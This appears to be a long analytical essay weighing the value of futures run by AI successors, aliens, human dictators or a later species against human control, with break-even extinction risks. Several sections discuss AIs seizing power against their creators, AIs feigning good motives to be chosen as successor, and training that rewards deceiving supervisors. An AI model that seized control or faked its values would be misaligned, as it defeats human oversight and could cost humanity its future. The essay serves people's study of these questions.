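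When MacAskill gives each of five factors a random value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. He compares this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression or chronic pain. Without that one problem their life might be exceptionally good, but while it lasts their wellbeing may be closer to an average person's.

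The comparison is persuasive for pain, which can spoil everything else in a life, but not every shortcoming does that. If the parts of value add up, losing one of five equal parts removes a fifth of the total, and endless bliss without variety is worth 0.8. The scores also have no natural scale. The only way to decide that a civilisation gets 0.7 for diversity is to judge how much its lack of diversity detracts from the whole, which is the point in dispute. The model illustrates well what fragility would mean but is not evidence that value is fragile.

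Multiplication also lowers the value of human-run futures. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with peace, abundance and hardly any animal suffering. It could still be far too small, pursue the wrong idea of wellbeing, or treat digital minds as property. Giving those minds full rights, and therefore control, might also be a mistake if human values are especially important. He estimates that if humanity survives and stays in control, the future will have only 5–10% of the value of the best feasible future.

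A handover should be compared with that flawed future, since it is the one people would be giving up. Suppose a human-run future scores 0.8 on each of five factors and the successor's scores 0.7. Multiplying the factors gives 0.33 and 0.17, so the successor's future is about half as good and the break-even risk is 49%. If humans also treated digital minds badly and scored only 0.3 on that factor, their result would fall to 0.12 and the successor's future would be better. The fragility of value counts against a successor only if the successor would make worse mistakes than people would.

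### Fussy and easygoing views

Moral theories differ on how many futures come close to the best one. MacAskill calls a view fussy if only a narrow range of futures does, and easygoing if many do. His more exact definition, with extinction again worth 0, considers a future that nobody makes a serious effort to steer towards the best outcome. A view is fussy if, on that view, such a future has only a tiny chance, say under 1%, of being at least half as good as the best.

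Under total utilitarianism, a good future can still fall far short of the best possible one, because value grows in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that used all the galaxies could also lose most of the possible value if the best use of matter is far better than nearly every other use. As evidence that experiences can differ this much, MacAskill mentions a survey in which over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is suggestive at best, since respondents were comparing memories, and an experience that is twice as intense is not necessarily twice as valuable.

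Many people think instead that value levels off, so that past some point, adding more good things hardly improves a future. MacAskill argues that most versions of this view are also fussy, though it sounds more easygoing. The last two rows of the table assume that value levels off early enough for one civilisation to get near the limit.

| How value grows | What a future needs to reach half the value of the best | Result |
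|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | Most of the reachable universe, put to almost exactly the best use | Fussy |
| Levels off for the universe as a whole | The same, because one civilisation adds so little to a vast universe that the curve is practically straight | Fussy |
| Levels off for humanity's own contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
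| Levels off for humanity's own contribution, after subtracting bad from good | A modest surplus of good over bad | Easygoing |

Suppose good and bad are counted separately, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value, while one miserable solar system gets equally far towards the lower limit. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would then lose at least half of its possible value if life around just one of those stars were miserable.

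Subtracting bad from good first avoids this but has another odd result. Suppose a million galaxies of misery are exactly balanced by enough happy galaxies. The whole is then worth no more than extinction, yet adding a single happy solar system makes it nearly as good as possible. If there is also no limit to how bad a future can be, the view may even favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one.

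MacAskill concludes that a fussy view is probably correct. But he considers only views that put a consistent numerical value on every possible future, and he accepts that most people today probably don't have one. He also mentions a person who thinks the future is about as good as it could be if they, their friends and their family live well and nothing too terrible happens elsewhere. He doubts that anyone reading his essays thinks this way, but plenty of other people might. They would lose very little under a successor that treated them and their families well, even if it used the distant galaxies for something they would find pointless.

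### What a small share can save

A successor might leave 1% of the reachable universe for human purposes and use the rest for its own. Suppose the other 99% has no value to humans but does no harm.

If value grows in proportion to resources, keeping 1% of the universe saves 1% of the value, and humanity should accept up to a 99% risk of extinction to keep control. If value levels off, the answer depends on how early it does so. On one simple curve, the value of a share *s* is proportional to *s* / (*s* + *k*), where *k* is the share that yields half the limiting value. If *k* is a thousandth of the universe, keeping 1% saves about 91% of the value, and the break-even risk falls to 9%. This successor would even pass Christiano's test. If *k* is a tenth of the universe, keeping 1% saves a tenth of the value, and the break-even risk rises to 90%.

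The same offer can therefore be almost as good as staying in control or almost as bad as extinction, even if the successor's values stay the same. How the successor uses the other 99% still matters, because suffering there could outweigh everything good in the human share.

Someone who thinks the straight line and the early-levelling curve are equally likely could average 0.01 and 0.91 and value the offer at 0.46. This treats a future with full human control as equally valuable on both views, which MacAskill rejects. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future had to be worth the same on every view, this discovery would have cut the weight of total utilitarianism to less than a billionth of what it was before, which he finds absurd. He thinks views on which value keeps growing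 should usually count for more, because more is at stake on them. But he recommends setting aside a small share for easily satisfied views, since little is lost by doing so.

### Convergence after reflection

Different value systems might also converge once their holders have thought for long enough. If a successor and humanity would eventually want the same things, humanity would lose little in the long run by handing over the future, apart from whatever went wrong before then.

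MacAskill thinks convergence would produce a very good future only if most people with power arrived at the right moral view and were motivated to act on it. They would need to want whatever is best, and so be willing to change course if they discovered they had been wrong.

People already agree about much, such as the value of health and freedom, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement could end when technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, for instance when someone who wants pure bliss and someone who wants every preference satisfied start designing new kinds of minds. MacAskill compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

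Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge it by the values it produced. Some agreement comes from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might not want to hear that their deepest values are wrong. Great wealth might make people more altruistic once they had everything they wanted for themselves. So far this effect looks weak. MacAskill estimates that billionaires give away around 6% of the income their wealth could earn, although that amount may be 20–50% of what they actually spend.

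MacAskill's main argument against convergence is based on metaethics, the study of what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions, the correct view may well seem alien to most people. They might accept it and not act on it, or avoid learning about it at all. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

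This means that replacing humans with AIs would lose less than it first seems to. People who insist on human control often assume that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs. MacAskill thinks this is less likely than either everyone converging or no one converging, because shared human nature is too weak to lead everyone to the same very specific values. If people do converge, it is probably for some other reason, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might lead AIs and aliens to the same values too. If people don't converge, futures run by other humans would also be nearly worthless by one's own standards.

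However, this conclusion depends on only a tiny range of futures counting as good. On an easygoing view, which accepts a wider range, people might be similar enough to be satisfied with one another's futures but still be unhappy with an AI's.

Several things could keep minds from converging when they otherwise would. Competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it, false ideas could spread because they are catchy, or whoever was in control early on could lock in their values before reflecting on them, which a successor could do on its first day.

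### Trade between value systems

Agents whose values never converge can still make bargains. If one person cares most about recycling and another about litter, the first can agree to stop littering if the second starts recycling, and both will think the world has improved.

Larger trades could preserve far more value. Suppose two groups each own half of every galaxy. One wants only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while the other wants as many happy beings as possible, anywhere. Each starts with half of what it wants. If they trade, the first group gets all of the Milky Way and the second gets all the other galaxies, so each ends up with nearly everything it wants. MacAskill adds that groups can sometimes use the same resources for both their aims. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings that are both very happy and very wise.

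Trade helps much less when groups each want all the galaxies for incompatible purposes. If neither values the other's projects, each keeps its half. Similar groups can be the worst trading partners. MacAskill gives the example of two believers who both value worship but worship different gods, either of whom could make a better deal with an environmentalist.

His rough guess is that altruists might be ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing with resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would then make up about 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies. Even if everyone outside this group sold their claims cheaply, altruists might get only about 1% of the universe, which is a poor result if value grows in proportion to resources.

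A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also adds people whose values differ from one's own, and he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a good reason not to treat every new agent as a loss. But newcomers on Earth can make everyone richer through their work and ideas, whereas the number of reachable galaxies is fixed.

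Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Suppose 1% of all resources go to carrying out such threats and the other 99% go to good uses. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad counts a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill thinks preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, but he is not sure any legal system could do it reliably.

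Trade also requires each side to have something to offer. As Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view, AIs with different aims might make deals with one another and leave out humans, who would be too weak to bargain. People would therefore have to make any deal before handing over control, while they still had something the successor wanted, and would need a way to enforce it afterwards. MacAskill expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help a great deal. He worries more about power ending up with a few people, who are less likely to include anyone with the right moral view, and about majorities banning things that minorities value highly.

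### What each side would have to show

People who would risk extinction to keep human control have to show that a successor would choose futures people would rate very badly, and that the humans likely to be in charge otherwise would do much better. Listing ways the successor's values could differ from human ones is not enough, and an argument that applies equally to other humans does not support human control. Those who would take the risk also have to explain why a negotiated share of the universe would not preserve most of what they care about. The easiest way is to defend the view that value keeps growing with resources, but on that view human-run futures probably fall far short too.

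If value levels off early, those who would hand over the future need good reason to expect that the successor would keep its promise to leave humanity a small share and would not fill the rest with suffering. If they rely on convergence, they have to show that reflection would lead the successor and humanity to similar values, and that the successor would reflect before making permanent decisions. If value keeps growing and the two would not converge, a 1% share is worth only 1%, so the successor would have to do nearly as much good by pursuing its own aims as people would by pursuing theirs.

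## What other humans, aliens and AIs might do with the future

How much humanity would lose by handing over the future depends on who takes control. Several people who work on AI have compared three kinds of candidate: humans who seize power for themselves, species that evolved elsewhere, and AIs with their own aims. Some have given numerical estimates, but these are personal judgements, mostly made after little thought, and can't be checked against any past case.

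### A human who takes over

An aligned AI keeps the people it serves in control, but those people could be a small group or even one person. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought leans towards thinking that a takeover by so few people would be worse than one by the AI itself, though he calls his note rough.

Humans fall well short of their own moral standards, and Davidson thinks this is because evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it. Society corrects some of this, but nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all day. AI developers, by contrast, can monitor a model constantly during training, and they work hard to reward honesty, open-mindedness and kindness. Davidson found the models of early 2025 much nicer than most people.

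The comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would seize power, though, rather than average ones. Davidson suspects that a human who seized power would be self-obsessed and callous, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange aims would have no reason to be cruel for the sake of cruelty. But people often do terrible things as a means to an end, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less need to mistreat anyone.

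A takeover is also evidence that the AI's aims are bad, since its developers must have failed to make it behave as they intended. Davidson thinks this evidence is only moderate. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and other people's authority, and training could fail to instil that respect but still produce fairly good aims. He also expects any AI able to take over to be too competent to make ruinous mistakes, for instance when responding to threats. A human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking an AI's advice.

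Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about the risk of extinction. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, because hardly any competent human wants that. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this claim. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine he preferred might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader answered that most human desires involve other people, even if the desire is to see them cower, and that survivors could one day build a better world.

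The hope of recovery is a good reason to prefer most dictatorships to extinction. That reason is weaker when the dictator has superintelligent help, because such a dictator might never die or lose power. If the dictatorship is permanent, its value depends on how the dictator uses the galaxies, which could be anything from generous to horrifying.

Davidson's argument implies that succeeding at alignment is worth less than 1, though he gives no figures. For example, if success had a 30% chance of leaving one person in charge, and that person's future were worth 0.2, success would be worth 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76. The break-even risk for a successor worth 0.5 would then fall from 50% to 34%, and a successor worth 0.8 would be worth more than successful alignment.

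People who rank the two takeovers the other way may have to accept that some human takeovers would be improvements, as one critic of efforts to prevent AI-assisted coups has pointed out. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, a human takeover that ended the race to build AI would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. But valuing a future under a dictator at 90% of its potential requires a lot of faith in whoever takes over.

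### A species that evolved elsewhere

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined that a randomly chosen alien species arrived tomorrow, having solved its own alignment problem. The aliens would then arrange the reachable universe as they would want it if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Soares expects the result to be a lot better than an empty universe but far worse than what humans would do.

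Soares thinks a future left to aliens would be better than nothing because many aliens would probably be what he calls brethren, who want very different things from humans but create civilisations that humans would be right to celebrate. He guesses that brethren are more common than species that turn galaxies into something worthless. He thinks truly bad cases, such as conscious sadists, are fairly rare, although humans prove that consciousness and sadism can go together.

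Soares expects aliens to do much worse than humans because what humans would value after reflection is complicated, and evolution elsewhere would probably have produced different values. Human concern for strangers, for example, may be an accident. Early humans depended on people outside their families and couldn't calculate the advantage of each act of kindness. Their circumstances then changed too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. A species with a different history might trade with humans only because it couldn't safely kill them.

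This can sound parochial, but Soares replies that tolerance towards strange creatures is itself a human value, which aliens may or may not share. A tolerant person can still care what others do with the universe, and would want to protect a weaker alien species if another were about to wipe it out.

Similar values also make extreme outcomes more likely. Aliens that evolved consciousness are more likely to care about conscious experiences, so they could create far better or far worse ones than an unconscious species could. Soares puts the odds at two or three to one that few advanced alien species are conscious, but sees about a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contains a huge mistake. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is unconscious but still one of the brethren. He thinks people might prefer a universe of fascinating but unconscious creatures to an empty one.

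He ranks aliens below humans, and his odds for a human future without superintelligence are the baseline for that comparison. Those odds assume that humans never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own intelligence, and that no aliens or alien-built AIs interfere.

| Outcome | Meaning | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
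| Pretty good | At least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Middling, with much conscious experience | No worse than an empty universe | 7% |
| Middling, with little or none | No worse than an empty universe | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

A weak utopia could still be far worse than the best possible future. Soares suspects, without much confidence, that a universe run by aliens would be worse than this human one by orders of magnitude. If that means at least a hundred times worse, the alien future is worth less than 0.01 on a scale where the best future is worth 1. Assuming that aligned AI would achieve nearly the best future and that extinction is worth nothing, humanity should then accept a risk of extinction above 99% rather than hand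 the future to a random alien species.

Soares would be glad to meet aliens, even though humans would then control fewer galaxies. But he thinks much of the value would come from the two civilisations getting to know each other, which could not happen if aliens inherited an empty Earth.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is much more optimistic about aliens. In December 2023, in the discussion under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), he wrote that a universe in alien hands might have 50–90% of the value of one under human control. The break-even risk would then be only 10–50%, and an alien species at the top of the range would just pass Christiano's test. Greenblatt's main worry was how often aliens would be sadistic or lack empathy. He would also be pretty happy to hand the future to dogs if someone had carefully made them as intelligent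 as humans.

Greenblatt's and Soares's figures for aliens differ by a factor of at least 50, partly because Greenblatt gives less weight to any of his values that seem to be accidents of evolution. Soares thinks those accidents include the sympathy and tolerance that make a future worth having. Greenblatt also feels that aliens are in roughly the same position as humans and that he should be fairly comfortable swapping places with them, partly for reasons of fairness.

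### AIs that seize power

Greenblatt estimated that AI takeover would have only 10–30% of the value of human control, so the break-even risk is 70–90%. He asked for numbers from Matthew Barnett, who had started the discussion and disagreed with most effective altruists about AI risk. Barnett valued aligned AI at 100% if built the next day and 50% if built in a hundred years, and unaligned AI at 15% if built the next day and 25% if built in a hundred years.

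Asked why a century's delay would halve the value of aligned AI, Barnett explained that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people, communities and values that exist now, much of which will be gone in a century. If people could have aligned AI straight away, his 15% would justify a risk of up to 85%. If they had to wait a century, aligned AI would be worth only 50%, and the break-even risk would fall to (0.50 − 0.15)/0.50, or 70%.

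| Who would run the future | Whose judgement | Value | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | Greenblatt | 0.5–0.9 | 10–50% |
| A random alien species | Soares | Below 0.01 | Above 99% |
| AIs that seize power | Greenblatt | 0.1–0.3 | 70–90% |
| Unaligned AI now, if aligned AI is available now | Barnett | 0.15 | 85% |
| Unaligned AI now, if aligned AI takes a century | Barnett | 0.15, against 0.5 | 70% |

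The people who gave these figures don't all measure value the same way. Greenblatt cares mostly about how the far future uses its resources, while Barnett gives a lot of weight to people alive now. Greenblatt said he had spent about one day thinking about how AI control compares with human control. He guessed that all the people whose opinions he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it. His range for AIs includes Christiano's guess of 25%, but he had read Christiano's post and broadly agreed with it, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

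### Why it matters that the AI took over

In his figure for AIs, Greenblatt assumes that they have seized power against their creators' wishes. He thinks such a takeover is strong evidence that the creators failed to give them good values. He would expect better of smart AIs that didn't take over, whether because they weren't quite clever enough or for some other reason.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Half of all advanced AIs would create a future worth 0.8, and the other half one worth 0.1, so the average is 0.45. The good ones seize power 10% of the time and the bad ones 60% of the time. Bad AIs then carry out six in seven takeovers, and the average future after a takeover is worth 0.2. The break-even risk is 55% for a randomly chosen AI but 80% for one that has taken over.

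Davidson's point about obedience could weaken or remove this effect. If AIs with good aims are just as likely to seize power as the others, the average after a takeover stays at 0.45. Barnett also doubted that a takeover would be strong evidence of bad values, and he found the word "takeover" too vague. He thought AIs would almost inevitably take over in some sense that need not be bad, and that a bad takeover was unlikely. Greenblatt said he meant something like a coup or a revolution, and put the probability at perhaps 25%.

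The distinction matters for a handover because people would choose the successor, and it would not have seized power. Greenblatt's 10–30% estimate is for the unwanted AI that a failed attempt at alignment might produce. It is too pessimistic for a successor that people had selected carefully, unless the successor had fooled them, in which case it would have a lot in common with an AI that seized power.

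### Whether training on human data brings AIs closer to people

Barnett found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers try hard to give them human values, whereas nothing would push aliens toward human values. He compared Greenblatt's view to preferring aliens over humanity's own genetically engineered descendants, and suspected a bias in favour of creatures that evolved.

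Greenblatt replied by describing how training might go. An AI spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting the next word of low-quality web pages and machine-written text. Its developers then select strongly for results, which in some cases favours versions that deceive their supervisors and ruthlessly pursue reward. He thought training would probably go somewhat better than this. Barnett answered that evolution and upbringing also reward deceit, and that aliens and humans can be ruthless too.

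Soares also prefers aliens to AIs, because of how their minds form. Evolution selects for survival across generations and builds each brain from a small set of genes, often in creatures that live in societies. He thinks such a process is more likely to produce something like kindness than one that selects for whatever makes a machine capable as quickly as possible. He only outlines his reasons, and no one has observed an alien. His reasons are still relevant to Barnett's argument, because a mind can read about kindness without becoming kind, just as a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest.

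Davidson is closer to Barnett. He expects AIs to care about things humans would recognise, because humans and AIs divide the world into similar concepts. A critic in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that networks trained by trial and error often learn goals their trainers never intended. One system that was supposed to identify tumours, for example, had learned to identify rulers. Another reader pointed out that rulers are a familiar human concept, so the example shows only that AIs may not want what people tell them to want.

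That reply is correct, but it doesn't help Davidson much, because a universe full of rulers would be easy to understand and worth almost nothing. To justify a high value for *v*, human data would have to give AIs good aims as well as familiar concepts.

### Whether the successor would be conscious

If only conscious beings can have lives worth living, an unconscious successor adds value only by creating conscious ones. Barnett argued in 2024 that unaligned AIs would probably be conscious themselves. Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, and the last ancestor they shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago.

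He also points out that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, and hardly any require biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, a thought is conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, which could happen in a computer. Barnett thinks that if developers train AIs to cope with complex physical environments, the pressure towards consciousness could be as strong as it was for animals.

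He adds that a being with strange goals can still feel real satisfaction. A person's wish for a luxury watch doesn't seem much nobler to him than an AI's wish for a paperclip, but fulfilling either could make somebody happy.

Soares believes almost the opposite. He is about 90% confident that if people created hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. To show that powerful behaviour doesn't require experience, he describes a time machine that carries out a random series of actions and restarts history unless the universe ends up full of paperclips. An observer would see it overcome every obstacle as if by brilliant planning, although it does no thinking.

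He suspects that human consciousness depends on an odd shortcut in how brains represent themselves, which other minds could do without. People can easily miss this because they see minds everywhere, even in stick figures. He imagines that what matters morally is a silent comment, "I sneezed", which humans make to themselves after sneezing. Seeing a dog sneeze would then be no evidence that it makes the comment too.

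The time machine proves that unconscious optimisation is possible in principle, but nobody could build one, and any mind that could be built may need some of the machinery that makes humans conscious. Soares also does not set out the theory of consciousness behind his 90%. But his sneezing example exposes a weakness in Barnett's argument. People believe octopuses are conscious largely because of how they behave, and if that evidence is unreliable, the claim that consciousness evolved twice is unreliable too.

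This disagreement can change the break-even risk a lot. Suppose a successor's future would be worth 0.3 if its members were conscious and nothing if they were not. If the chance that they are conscious is 50%, the future has an expected value of 0.15 and the break-even risk is 85%. If the chance is 1%, the break-even risk is 99.7%.

### Deliberate altruism and ordinary consumption

Conscious AIs might still do less good than humans if only humans would set out to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett doubts that humans would do much of this. Few people are total utilitarians, and people are having fewer children. When humans bring other conscious creatures into existence, they usually do so for some other purpose, such as meat. Most people also want to keep nature wild, even where a utilitarian would prefer data centres full of happy digital minds.

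Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend on whether conscious AIs were cheaper to run, as it would in a world of unaligned AIs. A small number of very rich humans might enjoy less total happiness than a huge population of poorer AIs. And since AIs learn moral concepts from human writing, some might be more utilitarian than people. He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, aligning AI could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

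Greenblatt objected to this argument because someone who deliberately uses computers to create the best possible lives could get vastly more value from them than arises as a by-product of ordinary work and spending. The comparison between humans and AIs then depends mostly on how much each would devote to this purpose and how well they would do it. Selfish humans and selfish AIs largely cancel out. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on something like his own values, and AIs to do so less, because training may leave AIs with complicated and somewhat distorted aims.

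Barnett answered that an AI's happiness counts for just as much if its motive is selfish, so an AI that gave itself an extremely intense pleasure would do as much good as one that gave the same pleasure to someone else. Greenblatt replied that selfish agents have little reason to create more beings like themselves, so the happiness of ten billion rich people would be tiny compared with what the same resources could support.

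The dispute depends on how much more good comes from deliberate efforts to create good lives than from other spending. For example, humans might devote 1% of their resources to such efforts and AIs 0.01%, with all other spending producing one unit of value per unit of resources. If deliberate effort is a thousand times as productive, the human future is worth about 11 and the AI future a tenth of that, about 1.1, so the break-even risk is 90%. If deliberate effort is only ten times as productive, the two futures are worth 1.09 and 1.00, and the break-even risk is 8%.

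Greenblatt's point is persuasive for anyone who thinks value keeps growing with resources, but it doesn't show that humans would aim for good lives more often than AIs would. If the AIs devoted 2% of their resources to good lives instead of 0.01%, and deliberate effort were a thousand times as productive, their future would be almost twice as good as the human one.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used a simple model to argue that humans are the better bet. The model assumes a million possible values, of which humans hold a thousand, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of those thousand equal weight, so yours get a thousandth. An unaligned AI has a random selection of the million, so the expected weight on yours is only a millionth. The unaligned AI is then worth a thousandth as much to you as the aligned one, and the break-even risk is 99.9%.

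The result follows almost entirely from the assumption that the AI's values are drawn at random, which Barnett denies. If the successor AI gave half its weight to human values and half to random ones, it would be worth about half as much as aligned AI, and the break-even risk would be about 50%.

Barnett also asked whether Shah was equally worried about future generations of humans, whose values nobody can predict either. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed as a tradition 500 years ago. Shah said he would be worried if his descendants believed in glorious wars and slavery and had the power to spread them across the universe. He still expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs, because the humans would share more of his background.

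### What current models can tell us

Experiments offer a little direct evidence about AIs' values. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected several in which language models played games that economists use to study people. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divided it more fairly than human players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, against 37% for humans.

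Other models behaved differently. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that had betrayed it once. Meta's Llama 2 was forgiving, but Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. In one experiment, successive generations of AI agents could see how their peers had recently behaved before deciding whether to give to them. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably formed cooperative communities, while those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up refusing to help one another.

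All these models are old now, but the differences between them are still informative. Developers built them in broadly similar ways, mostly from human writing, yet the models got opposite results on the same test. A single figure for "AI" may therefore hide as much variation as a single figure for "humans". This is a reason to prefer a chosen successor to a random one, provided that people can tell which models have better values.

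As the commenter noted, the models had nothing to gain or lose by being generous, because they could not spend the money. The games also measure how an agent treats other players, whereas a successor would mainly have to decide what to do with galaxies that belong to nobody, and an AI that divides money fairly could still have no interest in creating good lives there.

Training may also change what models care about. Davidson expected future models to learn mostly from tasks scored by computer, such as programming. These tasks could teach drives like finishing on schedule and avoiding anything unnecessary, which would be poor guides to running a civilisation. He thought such an AI might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value, because it would keep some of the kindness it was trained to have. As one remedy, he suggested training programming AIs in simulated companies,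 where they deal with colleagues and customers, and where people sometimes check how well they behave.

A model might also be pretending to have good motives. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considered whether GPT-4 could be lying about its motives, or could understand human morality without caring about it. He thought it more plausible that its good behaviour was real and had generalised naturally from training, though he accepted that smarter systems might be harder to align.

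This seems reasonable for GPT-4, which showed little sign that it could have kept up such an elaborate pretence. The same behaviour is weaker evidence about a successor intelligent enough to know that people were deciding whether to give it the universe, because a selfish AI and a kind one would then have the same reason to behave well. Barnett himself observed that people face this problem with one another. What people say they would do as dictator of the world often differs from what they would do with the power.

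## What follows if humanity dies out

Human extinction has a value above zero if others would eventually make good use of the resources humanity could have used. One can estimate this value, *e*, by multiplying the share of those resources that others would use by how well they would use them compared with aligned AI. If they used half the resources half as well as aligned AI, *e* would be 0.25.

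### Another species on Earth

Many things that could kill every human would leave other animals alive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that an engineered pandemic probably wouldn't wipe out species distantly related to humans, because pathogens rarely spread between genetically distant animals. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. If evolution tends to produce greater intelligence over time, humanity's extinction might only delay the settlement of space. The expansion of the universe would carry more galaxies out of reach during the delay, but a later species could still use much of what humanity would have used.

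There is little evidence that evolution tends to produce technological species. Several groups of animals have evolved large brains, but only one species has developed advanced technology. That one case doesn't show that the outcome was likely, because nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't happened.

In *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) proposed helping a later species survive by leaving it carefully chosen messages. He roughly calculated that a $10 million programme could make extinction from causes other than AI about 1/300 less bad. In an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he compared this to sending a message back to the year 1700. The message could contain lessons from history and research on keeping the peace, but no hints that would speed up the development of weapons. He would especially want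 to warn the species about AI alignment, which it might not have thought of.

Christiano thought that text etched in rock could last long enough. Making sure anyone found it would be harder, because whatever people leave on the surface ends up deep underground, so he expected to spend most of the money on a landmark. The finders would share no language with humans and perhaps few concepts, so he suggested sending them a lexicon of 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempted definitions. By 2019 he considered $100 million a more realistic budget, and thought that work on AI risk would probably do more good.

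The interview mentions an improvement of one percentage point in the later species' chance of survival. This would make extinction 1/300 less bad only on the seemingly optimistic assumption that a surviving later species would be worth about a third as much as humanity, after allowing for the chance that it never evolves or never finds the message.

### How much aliens would take over

Other civilisations could also arrive from elsewhere. The civ-saturation hypothesis holds that if humanity never spread into space, other civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources humanity would have used. Proponents estimate this share at 84%.

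Their calculation requires estimates of how common spacefaring civilisations are, how much of humanity's share would stay unclaimed if they were that common, and how much weight to give each possibility. These estimates depend on a model of how civilisations spread. In Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model, some civilisations expand in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. They keep whatever they reach first, prevent newcomers from evolving there, and stop only where they meet one another. If one of them never appears, its neighbours expand into the space it would have taken.

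Tristan Cook extended this model in simulations in 2022. In these, if humanity dies out, others claim on average about 84% of what it would have used, and the other 16% stays unclaimed. The proponents got the 16% by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. They got 18% when they judged the same graph by eye. They also use a more conservative calculation by Lukas Finnveden from 2019, in which humanity can expect to get only 5% of the universe it could otherwise reach, because others get to the rest first. Without humanity, others would claim 64% of that 5%, and 36% would stay empty.

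Both results depend heavily on the weights. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the sparse one, humanity is alone and could use everything within reach. In the crowded one, it gets only a tenth as much, and its neighbours would recover 90% of that if it died out. Someone who weights each universe only by what humanity itself would use there gives the sparse one ten times the weight, and so expects others to recover just 8% of humanity's resources.

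Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, can give a very different answer. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of today's humans, what humans choose here is evidence that all the copies choose the same way. If the crowded universe contains a hundred times as many copies as the sparse one, counting what all the copies would use raises the expected recovery from 8% to 82%.

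The real estimates change in the same way. Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of humanity's own choice, the share that others recover is probably below 50% using Cook's figures and below 1% using Finnveden's. Evidential decision theory gives higher numbers, but a causal decision theorist can also reach Finnveden's 64% by accepting the self-indication assumption, which that figure already uses. Under this assumption, a person's own existence is evidence for universes that contain more observers like them.

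Evidential reasoning can also make extinction look worse. If exact copies of humanity died out along with it, other civilisations could fill the space they left, because such copies are so rare. The proponents suspect that human choices are also evidence about what very different civilisations do, and think this would raise the 84% because crowded universes would count for even more. But if humanity's willingness to risk extinction is evidence that most civilisations take the same risk, fewer will survive to replace humanity.

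Others might reach humanity's share up to 40 billion years later than humanity would have, and many stars would have burned out by then. Roughly accounting for this lowers the 84% to 79%, but the chance that another species evolves on Earth would raise the figure.

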